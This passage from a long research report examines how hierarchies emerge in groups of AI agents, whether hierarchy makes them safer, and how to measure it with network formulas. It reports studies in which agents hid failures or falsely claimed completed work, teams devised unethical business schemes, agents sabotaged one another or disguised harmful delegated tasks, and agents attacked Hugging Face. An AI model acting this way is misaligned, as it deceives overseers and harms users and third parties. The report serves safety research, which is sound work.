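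Chance differences in training can give the same group a permanent leader or a rotating one, even when the task is the same. Chen and colleagues repeated the training from six random starting points for each of three layouts. With the target at the top left, leadership changed hands in three of the six runs, while Agent 1 led from beginning to end in the other three. Both patterns also appeared in the other two layouts.

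Chen and colleagues conclude that hierarchies emerge in teams with a joint objective, but their test was almost certain to give that result. They count any difference between two scores as a hierarchy, so they would classify a group as flat only if all three scores were exactly equal. The changes of leader are better evidence because they followed the stages of the task. Chen and colleagues attribute these changes partly to the agents' "effort", meaning learning, but the agents had finished training before these runs, so changes within a run more likely came from the task.

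The scores also measure influence rather than command. A driver responds to the lorry in front without taking orders from it. Tasks of this kind can explain why a group of AI agents would pay most attention to whichever agent holds a crucial file or has just made a breakthrough, but not why that agent would start to give orders.

### Learning whom to yield to

The box-pushers shared a goal. When agents' interests conflict, a ranking can help them in a different way, by sparing them harmful fights. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using small neural networks that had no language.

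They used the game of Chicken, in which each of two players chooses "hawk" or "dove". A hawk that meets a dove gains 5 points and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 points each. Each player wants to be the hawk, but only if the other is a dove.

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations of six agents, which met in random pairs and knew only which opponent they were facing. They counted one agent as dominant over another if it played hawk in their meetings more often, by over 55 percentage points. The agents learned to play hawk against some opponents and dove against others, and each population settled into a stable order.

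Which agent ended up on top was arbitrary. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared in only three populations each. Yet all but 17 of the hierarchies were true rankings, with no rock-paper-scissors loops. If a coin toss had settled each of the 15 pairs among the six agents, only about 2% of the results would have been free of loops.

Rachum and colleagues reduced the agents' ability to tell their opponents apart and found that this ability was a cause of the hierarchy. This makes sense, since an agent can't habitually yield to one particular opponent if all opponents look the same. Established agents also passed their hierarchy on to new populations. In the July incident, any agent could at first post under any name, which would have made stable relations between particular agents difficult.

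Dominance in this experiment means only that one agent yields to another when they compete for the same thing. The dominant agent does not assign work, and a ranking of six agents has no layers of management. The result also depends on a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both sides. It is relevant to AI agents that compete for computing time or the right to change a file, but much less so to agents that divide up a job.

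### Why conformity produces coalitions

Agents can also organise themselves without a leader by following the majority. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether language models would agree on an arbitrary choice. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*).

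Each agent began with one of two meaningless options, such as "k" or "z". The researchers then picked agents at random, one at a time, showed each a list of all the others' choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to do so.

For nearly every model, one formula described the probability that an agent would choose the option k:

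P(m) = ½ [ tanh(βm) + 1 ]

Here m is the share of agents that favour k minus the share that favour z, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The *majority force* β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses k or z with equal probability. The same formula describes how atoms in a simple model of a magnet come to point in the same direction.

Suppose 100 agents are split 60 to 40 in favour of k, so that m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses k with a probability just under 60%, so the majority does not grow. With β = 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority keeps growing. A lasting majority therefore forms only if β is above 1. For all the agents to agree within a reasonable time, β must also exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Between these two thresholds,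 a majority forms but some dissenters remain.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became practically unreachable. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and found no limit for several of them:

| Model | Limit found by De Marzo and colleagues | Limit found by *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents | About 1,600 (for Llama 3.3) |
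| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None up to 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | Not tested | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Not tested | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | None |

The two columns are not directly comparable because *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* places the limit where β falls to 1, an easier condition than complete agreement, and its method overestimates β in small groups. In the same paper, GPT-4o's majority force no longer fell with group size when the model received a count of the two options along with the list. GPT-4o could also tell which option was more common in a list of any length when asked only that. The limit therefore seems to come from the difficulty of reading a long list while making a choice, and models that read such lists well may have no limit.

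Conformity doesn't create layers, because every agent sees the same list and every choice on it counts once, so no agent has more influence than another. De Marzo and colleagues also started with 150 Llama agents and split any group that failed to agree, until the remaining groups were small enough to agree. A diagram of these splits shows only which group came from which, although it looks like an organisation chart. The researchers' rules caused the splits, since no agent could leave a group by itself. The result is a set of flat factions, which would be coalitions if their members then acted together.

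Majority-following could still help create a leader if agents were choosing whom to follow. A group that can agree on "k" for no reason might agree on a coordinator in the same way. De Marzo and colleagues did not test this, and their agents had no work to divide. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the study had found only "a basic ingredient" and had not shown that agents can cooperate on complex work.

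### Do large groups need layers?

Two older arguments start instead from what layers are good for. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, gave the better-known one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep interrupting them. Tempus adds one part at a time, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units.

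If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes a watch in only about one attempt in 23,000. Hora completes a unit in about 90% of attempts, and when interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon concluded that complex systems that develop from simpler ones will tend to be hierarchic, because systems with stable intermediate stages can form much faster than those without.

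The argument applies to AI agents to the extent that restarts, exhausted budgets or other events interrupt their work. A group that saves its work in finished pieces will lose less, so groups that get far with a long task will probably have divided it into parts within parts. But Simon used "hierarchy" for this kind of nesting, whether or not one part has authority over another. Hora's watch has layers even though he builds it alone. A flat group of agents could likewise build software from a shared store of finished modules, so the argument is no reason to expect a chain of command.

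The other argument does concern control. Arvid Aulin, who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and communication), proposed a "law of requisite hierarchy". *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993) describes it as follows: the weaker and less certain a system's available regulators (anything that keeps it on course despite disturbances), the more hierarchy it needs to achieve the same control. Aulin held that extra hierarchy can make up for weak regulators only "to a certain extent".

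If each supervisor can keep track of only four others, 4 workers need one layer of supervision and 64 workers need three. If each supervisor can keep track of eight, 64 workers need only two layers. By this reasoning, more capable AI agents should need flatter organisations. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that the depth of one self-organising system rose only from 1 to 2 as it grew from 4 to 64 agents. This fits the law but hardly tests it, because a test would have to vary the agents' ability while keeping the task and the quality of the result the same.

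Aulin's law also concerns what a group needs, but a group doesn't always develop the structure it needs. It may have too few layers and control its work badly. It may also develop a leader it would do better without, as the groups in *Silo-Bench* may have done on their hardest tasks.

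## Does hierarchy make a group of AI systems more dangerous or safer?

Researchers have found that some teams of AI agents behave less safely than a single agent, and that some hierarchies cope with a faulty member better than other groups. Neither finding shows whether hierarchy itself makes a group more dangerous or safer. Much depends on how the group divides its work, who is responsible for the whole, and whether information can reach whoever makes a decision by more than one route. Nearly all of the evidence comes from hierarchies that the experimenters designed.

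### The case for limits

One argument for limits is that an organised group can do things that none of its members could do alone. A coordinator can split a large job, including a harmful one, among hundreds of agents and combine the results. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

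Mistakes and bad aims can also spread downwards. Suppose agent A directs agents B, C and D, and each of them directs three more. A mistake by one of the nine agents at the bottom affects one part of the job, but a mistake in A's instructions can reach all twelve agents below it. Someone who deceives A can also influence all twelve.

A third worry is that responsibility becomes less clear as tasks pass down a chain of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, because a user can't reasonably check an agent several steps away. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds the same gap between neighbouring levels. The orchestrator has authority but sees little of a sub-agent's reasoning, while the sub-agent controls what happens but lacks the wider context. Poor records make this worse. In an example from *Auditable Agents*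 (2026), agent A gives agent B a task, and B obtains sensitive data from an outside service. The log shows B's request but not that A assigned the task.

Finally, a group may pursue an aim that nobody gave any of its members, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Orders seem to have played only a small part in that case, so it supports limiting groups more than limiting hierarchy.

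### The case against limits

Layers can also contain mistakes, if the agents higher up check the work below them. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each makes a mistake with probability p, and one surviving mistake ruins the whole. A central agent catches a share d of the mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, as *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) assumes in a similar model, the probability of failure is

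P = 1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]ⁿ

With eight agents and a 5% chance of a mistake in each part, the job fails about 34% of the time if nobody checks. If the central agent catches three quarters of the mistakes, it fails about 10% of the time. The benefit depends entirely on the share of mistakes the central agent catches, so a central agent that approves everything adds no protection. The formula leaves out the central agent's own mistakes, which spread furthest.

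A hierarchy with a human at the top is a means of oversight. The human can instruct one agent, ask it about the whole job and tell it to stop the others. In a flat group of fifty agents, the human might have to deal with each one. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* notes that in human organisations the chain of command determines who bears ultimate responsibility.

Oversight of this kind works only if accurate reports reach the top. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests in which researchers disrupted the environments of agents working for a human user. Some agents hid their failures or claimed to have completed operations they had not performed. A chain with more layers has more points where this can happen.

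Agents could still do harm without a hierarchy. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade press article, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put three Claude agents with incompatible instructions into one software project. The researchers warn that agents sharing a digital space can resort to sabotage and escalate conflicts. An agent with authority to settle such conflicts might prevent some of this.

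### Teams that put business before ethics

Experiments directly support the claim that groups behave worse than their members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, they wrote a consultant's proposal to a business client, and in the other two they wrote software. In each task, the most profitable answer conflicted with ethical behaviour.

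One client was a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. In its data, poorer customers and some minority communities brought in the most revenue because they often refinanced or paid late fees. In one example, a single agent refused to help exploit these customers and proposed fairer products instead. A team proposed targeting postal areas with low household incomes and included a plan for documenting the practice in case regulators objected.

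With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents, on average across the twelve tasks. In the consultancy tasks, a language model rated ethics on a seven-point scale adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, but they still scored 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal also rated the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

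The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the job into narrow parts, such as financial projections, and the agents assigned to them tended not to consider the ethics of the whole job. Some agents with a broader view objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in emails. The final proposal therefore came mostly from agents that had raised no objection.

Hierarchy itself seems to have mattered little. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and varying structures, roles and connections. The gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on structure. Hierarchical teams and teams built around a hub scored slightly lower on both ethics and business goals. Even flat teams divide up their work, which may be why removing the hierarchy did not solve the problem.

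The choice of model mattered more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gap in one software task, recommending news articles, did not shrink. GPT-4.1 showed no clear gap, partly because its single agents also scored low.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Srinivasan and colleagues, who had all worked on the earlier study, investigated why teams do worse. In their main example, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

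Each team had a manager and eight coders who could not contact each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Using a more capable model therefore did not remove the gap, although Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task.

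Much of the gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for safety failures. When they noticed a problem outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

Most attempts to fix this failed. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety or making coders report concerns to the manager. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with power to change any file. Teams with this arrangement performed within the range of single agents.

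The remedy gave one agent more authority, which is evidence against a rule that simply minimises hierarchy. But these teams already had a manager at the top, and having one had not protected them. They lacked an agent with both the duty and the power to look after the whole team's safety.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) also found that responsibility matters, but its results are less reassuring. It tested a defence that traces delegated tasks back to the agent that assigned them. For a DeepSeek model, the defence cut the rate of harmful delegation from 65% to 6%. For a GPT model, harmful delegation was already rare, and the defence backfired by raising the share of tasks that the agents executed in full from 37% to 53%. *Delegated Misalignment* attributes this rise to the delegating agent presenting problematic tasks in a way that made them harder for its subordinate to recognise.

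### Rank and obedience

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli and colleagues (2024) studied how agents of different social rank treat each other by having language models play a prison guard and a prisoner. They ran 2,000 conversations with five models in 200 scenarios, and examined both persuasion and antisocial behaviour such as harassment, toxic language and violence.

Antisocial behaviour was frequent and depended mostly on the agents' personalities, especially the guard's. The goal of the conversation affected persuasion but made almost no difference to antisocial behaviour. Conversations in which an agent achieved its goal tended to be less toxic. Campedelli and colleagues conclude that roles and authority can have harmful effects even when no human takes part.

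Every conversation had a guard and a prisoner, so the experiment can't show how the same models would have behaved as equals. A prison also suggests hostility, which an ordinary chain of command does not. The models are now old, and their behaviour varied considerably. Even so, the finding about guards supports the concern that a group's behaviour depends heavily on whoever is in charge.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) includes a more direct comparison, in which one agent made an unsafe request to another and the researchers varied which of the two had the higher status. The agent receiving the request was more likely to comply when it had the lower status. This is some of the clearest evidence that agents are less likely to resist a bad instruction when it comes from a superior.

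Peers and users can also push an agent towards unsafe behaviour. *Workerville* (2026) tested the same agent on the same task, with the same malicious instruction, under different social conditions. The agent behaved safely when peer norms and user pressure were protective, and unsafely when they were harmful. Limiting chains of command would not remove the influence of peers.

### Which groups withstand faults?

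Two studies of faults in groups of agents seem to contradict each other. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing systems, each with one faulty agent added, on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems and 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next.

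Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found the opposite ranking when they dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents. Their flat system succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.2% for the hierarchical system and 3.3% for the sequential one.

The details of the two studies largely resolve the contradiction. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, the top agent saw answers from several agents that had worked on the same sub-task, so it could compare a faulty answer with a sound one. In Zhou and colleagues' flat system, the worker's evidence reached the final decision by two routes, but in their hierarchical system it had only one. When the fault occurred before the second route could help, the three systems differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Both studies therefore favour groups whose decisions do not depend on a single source,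 whether those groups are flat or hierarchical.

The systems Huang and colleagues compared also differed in more than structure. One of the flat systems had only two agents, so one faulty agent was half the group. In the hierarchical systems, which had three or four agents, the faulty one was always a subordinate and never the agent that judged the answers. The 5.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a hierarchy copes with a faulty leader.

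*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats errors as an infection and gives some idea of the danger at the centre. An error grows at first if

βρ > δ

where β is how easily an error passes between connected agents, ρ is a number that rises as the group gains connections, and δ is the rate at which agents recover. In the experiments, errors reached their limit quickly in groups with a hub or with many connections, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. A hub that checks what it receives can stop an error, but a hub that passes everything on will spread it.

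### Central control and near-total autonomy

Most of these studies compare groups whose structure the researchers designed. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (March 2026) also tests groups that are free to organise themselves. It covers more than 25,000 runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison is a pilot of four protocols, or sets of coordination rules, with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini. Another language model scored the quality of the agents' work from 0.25 to 1.

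| Protocol | How the agents coordinate | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | They act in a fixed order, see all earlier work and choose their own roles | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to all the others | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | They announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | They see roles from past tasks and all decide at once | 0.503 |

The Shared protocol, which gives agents almost total autonomy, scored 21% below central control. Its agents could not see what the others were doing and duplicated each other's roles. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* cites this as a reason to set boundaries on self-organisation.

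Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared in the pilot. In a separate test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential (0.875) scored 14% higher than Coordinator (0.767). These results don't show that less hierarchy is better, because the protocols also gave agents different information. Sequential agents could build on finished work, while Shared agents had to guess. The experimenter also fixed the order in which Sequential agents acted.

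The effect of letting agents choose their own roles depended on the model. In a test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with this freedom, while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Group size had little effect in the range the study tested. On easy tasks, quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. All the tasks were synthetic, and the scores measure quality, so a high score doesn't mean a group behaved safely.

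### Has any study isolated hierarchy?

To isolate the effect of hierarchy, a study would have to change who has authority while keeping the group's size, communication and tasks the same. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, the average depth of the self-organised structure rose from 1.22 on the easiest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest, while quality fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Comparing only depth and quality could make the deeper structure seem responsible for a drop that the harder tasks caused.

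Differences in communication are also likely to be confused with the effects of hierarchy. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that flat teams did better than hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks, but the hierarchical teams also had more restricted communication. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), centralised and decentralised teams exchanged almost the same number of messages per turn (0.39 and 0.41) and had almost the same success rates (46.3% and 47.7%).

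*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes the most careful test of authority. For each of 43 laptops, two teams wrote a business report from product details and customer reviews. Both teams had the same five roles and the same models, tools and data. The manager could order up to two revisions in the hierarchical team but could only comment in the flat team.

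The flat teams' reports were more clearly written and slightly more useful, scoring 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness compared with 4.62 for the hierarchical teams' reports. The hierarchical teams processed 51.5% more text. Their first drafts were about as good as the flat teams' reports, which suggests that revision made them worse. The revised reports contained more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues argue that authority helps when a manager can verify the work, but their experiment does not show this, because both kinds of team already got almost all the verifiable facts right.

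Even this test changed more than authority. The hierarchical manager read the whole record of the work after each step, while the flat manager read only the latest contribution. Agachan and colleagues also measured quality rather than safety. Shen and colleagues come closest to isolating hierarchy's effect on safety, because they sampled 90 consultancies and used a statistical model to separate the effects of structure, size and connections. But that is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, and it covers only one kind of business. None of these studies isolates the effect of hierarchy on safety from both group size and communication.

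### From assigned to self-organised hierarchies

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would lead. In one partial exception, which *PAVE* (2026) summarises, GPT-4 agents that shared a limited resource elected a leader. Groups with an elected leader survived longer and had higher welfare than groups without one. The hierarchy was only partly self-organised, because the researchers set up the election.

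Some conclusions should apply however a hierarchy arises. An agent given a narrow task may overlook the wider consequences, whether the task came from an appointed orchestrator or an unplanned coordinator. A group that relies on one source of information is equally fragile in both cases. The results on rank apply less clearly to unplanned hierarchies, because experimenters told the agents which of them had the higher status. A coordinator that emerges during the work has no such label, although other agents may still treat its requests as instructions.

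The protective effects are the least likely to carry over to self-organised hierarchies. Srinivasan and colleagues had to tell the manager to appoint a safety lead, and a group that organises itself may never appoint one. The argument that hierarchy helps human oversight also depends on a human being at the top. If an unplanned coordinator directs the group, a human who instructs the original orchestrator may no longer control what the other agents do.

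## How can the degree of hierarchy in a group be measured?

An observer needs a numerical measure of hierarchy to compare two groups of agents, or one group before and after an unplanned coordinator appears. Network researchers have proposed many such measures. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, lists four main approaches just for flow hierarchies, such as military command. The best-known measures give conflicting results even for a group of seven agents, and when an agent starts giving orders without permission, one score can rise while another falls.

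The calculations below use three arrangements of six arrows, each with A at the top. In the star, A assigns work to all six others. In the chain, A assigns to B, B to C, and so on down to G. The third is a two-level tree:

```
            A
          /   \
         B     C
        / \   / \
       D   E F   G
```

### Layers and reach

Depth is the length of the longest chain. A gets the number 0, and every other agent gets one more than the highest number among the agents that assign work to it. The largest number is the depth, which is 1 for the star, 2 for the tree and 6 for the chain. The size of the layers does not affect depth, so the tree's depth would still be 2 if B and C had 500 subordinates each.

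Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek took a different approach in *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, where they defined hierarchy as unequal reach. Let R(i) be the share of the other agents that orders from agent i can reach, directly or through intermediaries, and let Rmax be the highest such share in the group. For N agents, the *global reaching centrality* is

GRC = sum over all agents i of [ Rmax − R(i) ] / (N − 1)

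In the star, A reaches everyone and the other six reach nobody. The six gaps of 1 add up to 6, and dividing by 6 gives a GRC of 1.00, the highest possible.

In the tree, A again reaches everyone, B and C each reach two of the six others, and the four agents at the bottom reach nobody. The gaps are 2/3 each for B and C and 1 for each of the bottom four. They add up to 5.33, which gives a GRC of 0.89.

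In the chain, each agent reaches one agent fewer than the agent above it. The gaps rise from 0 for A to 1 for G in steps of 1/6 and add up to 3.5, which gives a GRC of 0.58. GRC therefore ranks the three arrangements in the opposite order to depth.

### Do orders run in one direction?

Other measures start from the idea that orders in a hierarchy go down and don't come back up. David Krackhardt, who studied informal organisations, proposed one in 1994. Take every pair of agents in which orders from at least one can reach the other. Krackhardt's hierarchy score is the share of these pairs in which the reverse is impossible:

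K = pairs connected in one direction only / pairs connected in at least one direction

This is one of four conditions that Krackhardt used to describe a perfect organisation chart. The others are that the whole group is connected, that it has no more links than it needs to stay connected, and that any two agents have a closest common superior.

Everett and Krackhardt (2011), in *A second look at Krackhardt's graph theoretical dimensions of informal organizations*, pointed out that the original proposal never formally defined the relation that the arrows represent. The type of relation matters because someone who asks a colleague for advice also passes information to that colleague, whereas an order may carry information only downwards. For highly authoritarian organisations, they suggested counting the smallest number of members from whom orders could reach the whole group. That number is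 1 for the star, the tree and the chain. It would probably be much higher for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had many coordinators.

Luo and Magee (2010), in *Detecting Evolving Patterns of Self-Organizing Networks by Flow Hierarchy Measurement*, counted arrows instead of pairs. The journal *Complexity* published their paper in 2011. Their measure, which is itself called *flow hierarchy*, is

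flow hierarchy = arrows that are not part of any loop / all arrows

*Trophic incoherence*, which Mao and Tino used to track their simulated foragers, comes from the study of food webs. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, revised it to work on any network of arrows. The idea is to give each agent a level so that, as nearly as possible, the level rises by exactly 1 along every arrow. If an arrow of weight w runs from agent m to agent n, and h stands for level, the misfit is

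F = sum over all arrows of w × [ h(n) − h(m) − 1 ]² / sum of all w

Trophic incoherence is the lowest value of F that any choice of levels can produce. If all weights are 1, the best level for an agent is the average of the levels of the agents it is connected to, after adding 1 for each agent that assigns work to it and subtracting 1 for each agent it assigns work to. Trophic incoherence is 0 if every arrow rises by exactly one level and 1 if all connected agents end up on the same level. MacKay and colleagues found values of 0.08 for the food web of a Scottish estuary and 0.63 for trade between industries in the United States.

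The star, the tree and the chain all score perfectly on these measures. None contains a loop, so Krackhardt's score and flow hierarchy are both 1. Every arrow runs from one layer to the next, so trophic incoherence is 0. Measures of direction alone therefore can't distinguish a group with one boss and six subordinates from a chain of seven.

Flow hierarchy and trophic incoherence can't distinguish one boss with six subordinates from one subordinate with six bosses. Reversing every arrow turns the first group into the second but leaves flow hierarchy at 1 and trophic incoherence at 0. GRC falls from 1.00 to 0.03, because each of the six bosses can reach only one agent.

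### One arrow back to the top

Now suppose D, at the bottom of the tree, gives A a job and A accepts it. The six original lines of command are unchanged, but the new arrow completes a loop from A to B to D and back to A.

- **Depth** becomes undefined, as in any group with a loop.
- **Flow hierarchy** falls from 1 to 4/7, or 0.57. Three of the seven arrows are now in the loop, including the two that A and B were already using.
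- **GRC** falls from 0.89 to 0.61. A, B and D can each reach everyone, so their gaps are 0. C still has a gap of 2/3, and E, F and G have gaps of 1. These add up to 3.67, and 3.67/6 is 0.61.
- **Krackhardt's score** falls from 1 to 0.82. Of 17 connected pairs, the three among A, B and D now run both ways, which leaves 14.
- **Trophic incoherence** rises from 0 to 0.43. A trip round the loop has to end on the level where it began, so the rises along its three arrows must add up to 0. The best fit puts A, B and D on one level, which makes each of the three arrows wrong by 1. The other four fit exactly, so the result is 3/7.

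A similar arrow changes the chain's scores even more. If G assigns a job to A, the chain becomes a ring. Flow hierarchy, Krackhardt's score and GRC all drop to 0, and trophic incoherence rises to 1, the value that *Strong Connectivity in Real Directed Networks* (2022) gives for any directed ring.

Czégel and Palla (2015), in *Random walk hierarchy measure*, argue that a good measure should change this sharply, because every member of a ring has the same position and nobody is at the top. The argument is sound if all the arrows represent equally binding orders. But if G's "job" was a request for a file, that one request has removed six working lines of command from the score.

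A less drastic approach is to count the minimum number of arrows that must be removed to leave no loops. MacKay and colleagues mention this approach but note that it has defects. In the tree with D's extra arrow, the count is 1, which reflects how little has changed. But removing either D's extra arrow or the arrow from A to B would break the loop, so the count doesn't identify which arrow is out of place. An observer needs a record of the approved links to identify it.

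### A new coordinator can lower the score

An unplanned coordinator can add depth without creating a loop. For example, D in the original tree might start to assign work to F and G, which also continue to work for C. The longest chain would then run from A to B to D to F, raising the depth from 2 to 3.

GRC falls from 0.89 to 0.78 because B can now reach four agents instead of two, and D can reach two instead of none, which brings both closer to A's reach. The formula measures the gap in reach between the agent with the greatest reach and the rest, and an extra layer of coordinators narrows it. Under a cap on GRC, D's new role would therefore count as an improvement.

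Flow hierarchy and Krackhardt's score both stay at 1. Trophic incoherence rises only to 0.03, because F and G now take orders from agents on slightly different levels. Of Krackhardt's other conditions, the one against unnecessary links shows the change. Its score falls from 1 to 0.87 because the group has eight links and six would be enough to connect it. This score is useful for finding agents with two bosses, but it would fall by the same amount if a human had approved both new links.

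### Who yields to whom

Some hierarchies involve no assignments at all, like the order among the agents that Rachum and colleagues trained to play Chicken. Biologists who study dominance among animals often use an index that H. G. Landau published in 1951. Leiva, Solanas and colleagues, in *getlandau*, a page of software documentation, give it as

h = 12 / (N³ − N) × sum over all agents i of [ V(i) − (N − 1)/2 ]²

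where V(i) is the number of agents that i dominates. A tie counts as half.

For seven agents, the first factor is 1/28, and the average agent dominates three others. In a strict ranking, the agents dominate 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 others. The squared differences from 3 add up to 28, so h is 1. In rock-paper-scissors, h is 0. Chance alone produces scores well above 0 in small groups. According to Neumann's *h.index*, h would average 3/(N + 1), or 0.375 for seven agents, if coin tosses settled every pair.

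The index works poorly for chains of command. If we count one agent as dominating another when its orders can reach the other but not the reverse, and treat every other pair as tied, the chain scores 1, the tree 0.48 and the star 0.375. The star's score is the same as the average score when coin tosses decide every pair. It is this low because the six agents below A are all tied with each other, and they make up 15 of the 21 pairs. Adding D's arrow back to A even raises the tree's score from 0.48 to 0.80, because A, B and D now tie at the top and all three dominate the other four.

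### Which arrangement is the most hierarchical?

Czégel and Palla wanted a measure that would give a pyramid a higher score than either a star or a chain. Their method tries to trace orders back to their source. Imaginary walkers start at every agent and move up the arrows, from each agent to the agents that assign work to it. New walkers join at every step, while old ones gradually lose weight. A walker is less likely to move up to an agent with many direct subordinates, because such an agent has less attention for each of them. If p(i) is the share of the total weight that ends up at agent i, the score is

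H = √( N × sum of all p(i)² − 1 )

The score is 0 if every agent has an equal share. With the decay rate Czégel and Palla recommend, A ends up with 68% of the weight in the tree, 64% in the chain and 55% in the star. By this measure, the tree is the most hierarchical of the three and the star is the least.

| Measure | Star | Tree | Chain | Tree with D assigning to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 6 | Undefined |
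| Global reaching centrality | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Krackhardt's score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Flow hierarchy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Trophic incoherence (0 is most ordered) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Landau's index, ties as half | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Random-walk score | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 0.84 |

No single number ranks groups from flat to hierarchical. The star comes first by GRC and last by depth, and the tree comes first only by the random-walk score. The rankings differ because each formula correctly measures something different. Czégel and Palla prefer pyramids because orders travel only a short way and no agent has too many direct subordinates. In very large trees, their score is highest when each agent has about four. That is a reasonable view of good organisation, but the star might matter more for a safety rule, because one agent can misdirect all the others.

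It makes more sense to choose a measure by the question it answers:

| Measure | Question it answers | What an observer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Span | How many agents does one agent direct? | That agent's assignments |
| Depth | How many steps can a task travel down from the top? | Every chain of assignments |
| Global reaching centrality | How much greater is one agent's reach than everyone else's? | The whole graph |
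| Krackhardt's score | How often can orders travel between two agents in one direction only? | The whole graph |
| Flow hierarchy | What share of the arrows lies outside any loop? | The whole graph |
| Trophic incoherence | Do assignments run evenly from layer to layer? | The whole graph |
| Landau's index | Do the agents form a single ranking? | Who yields in every pair |
| Random-walk score | Can we trace orders back to a few sources? | The whole graph |

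Even a well-chosen measure needs a baseline. *Hierarchy measure for complex networks* reports a GRC of about 0.06 for networks of 2,000 points with randomly placed arrows, and 0.997 for random trees of the same size. GRC also falls as the number of arrows per agent rises, so a talkative group may score lower than a quiet one for that reason alone.

One remedy is to shuffle the arrows without changing how many enter and leave each point, and compare the real network with its shuffled versions. Czégel and Palla did this with dozens of networks. Networks of citations between papers had only moderate random-walk scores, but these were far higher than the scores of their shuffled versions. A network from the energy company Enron was less hierarchical than its shuffled versions.

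### Weights, time and missing arrows

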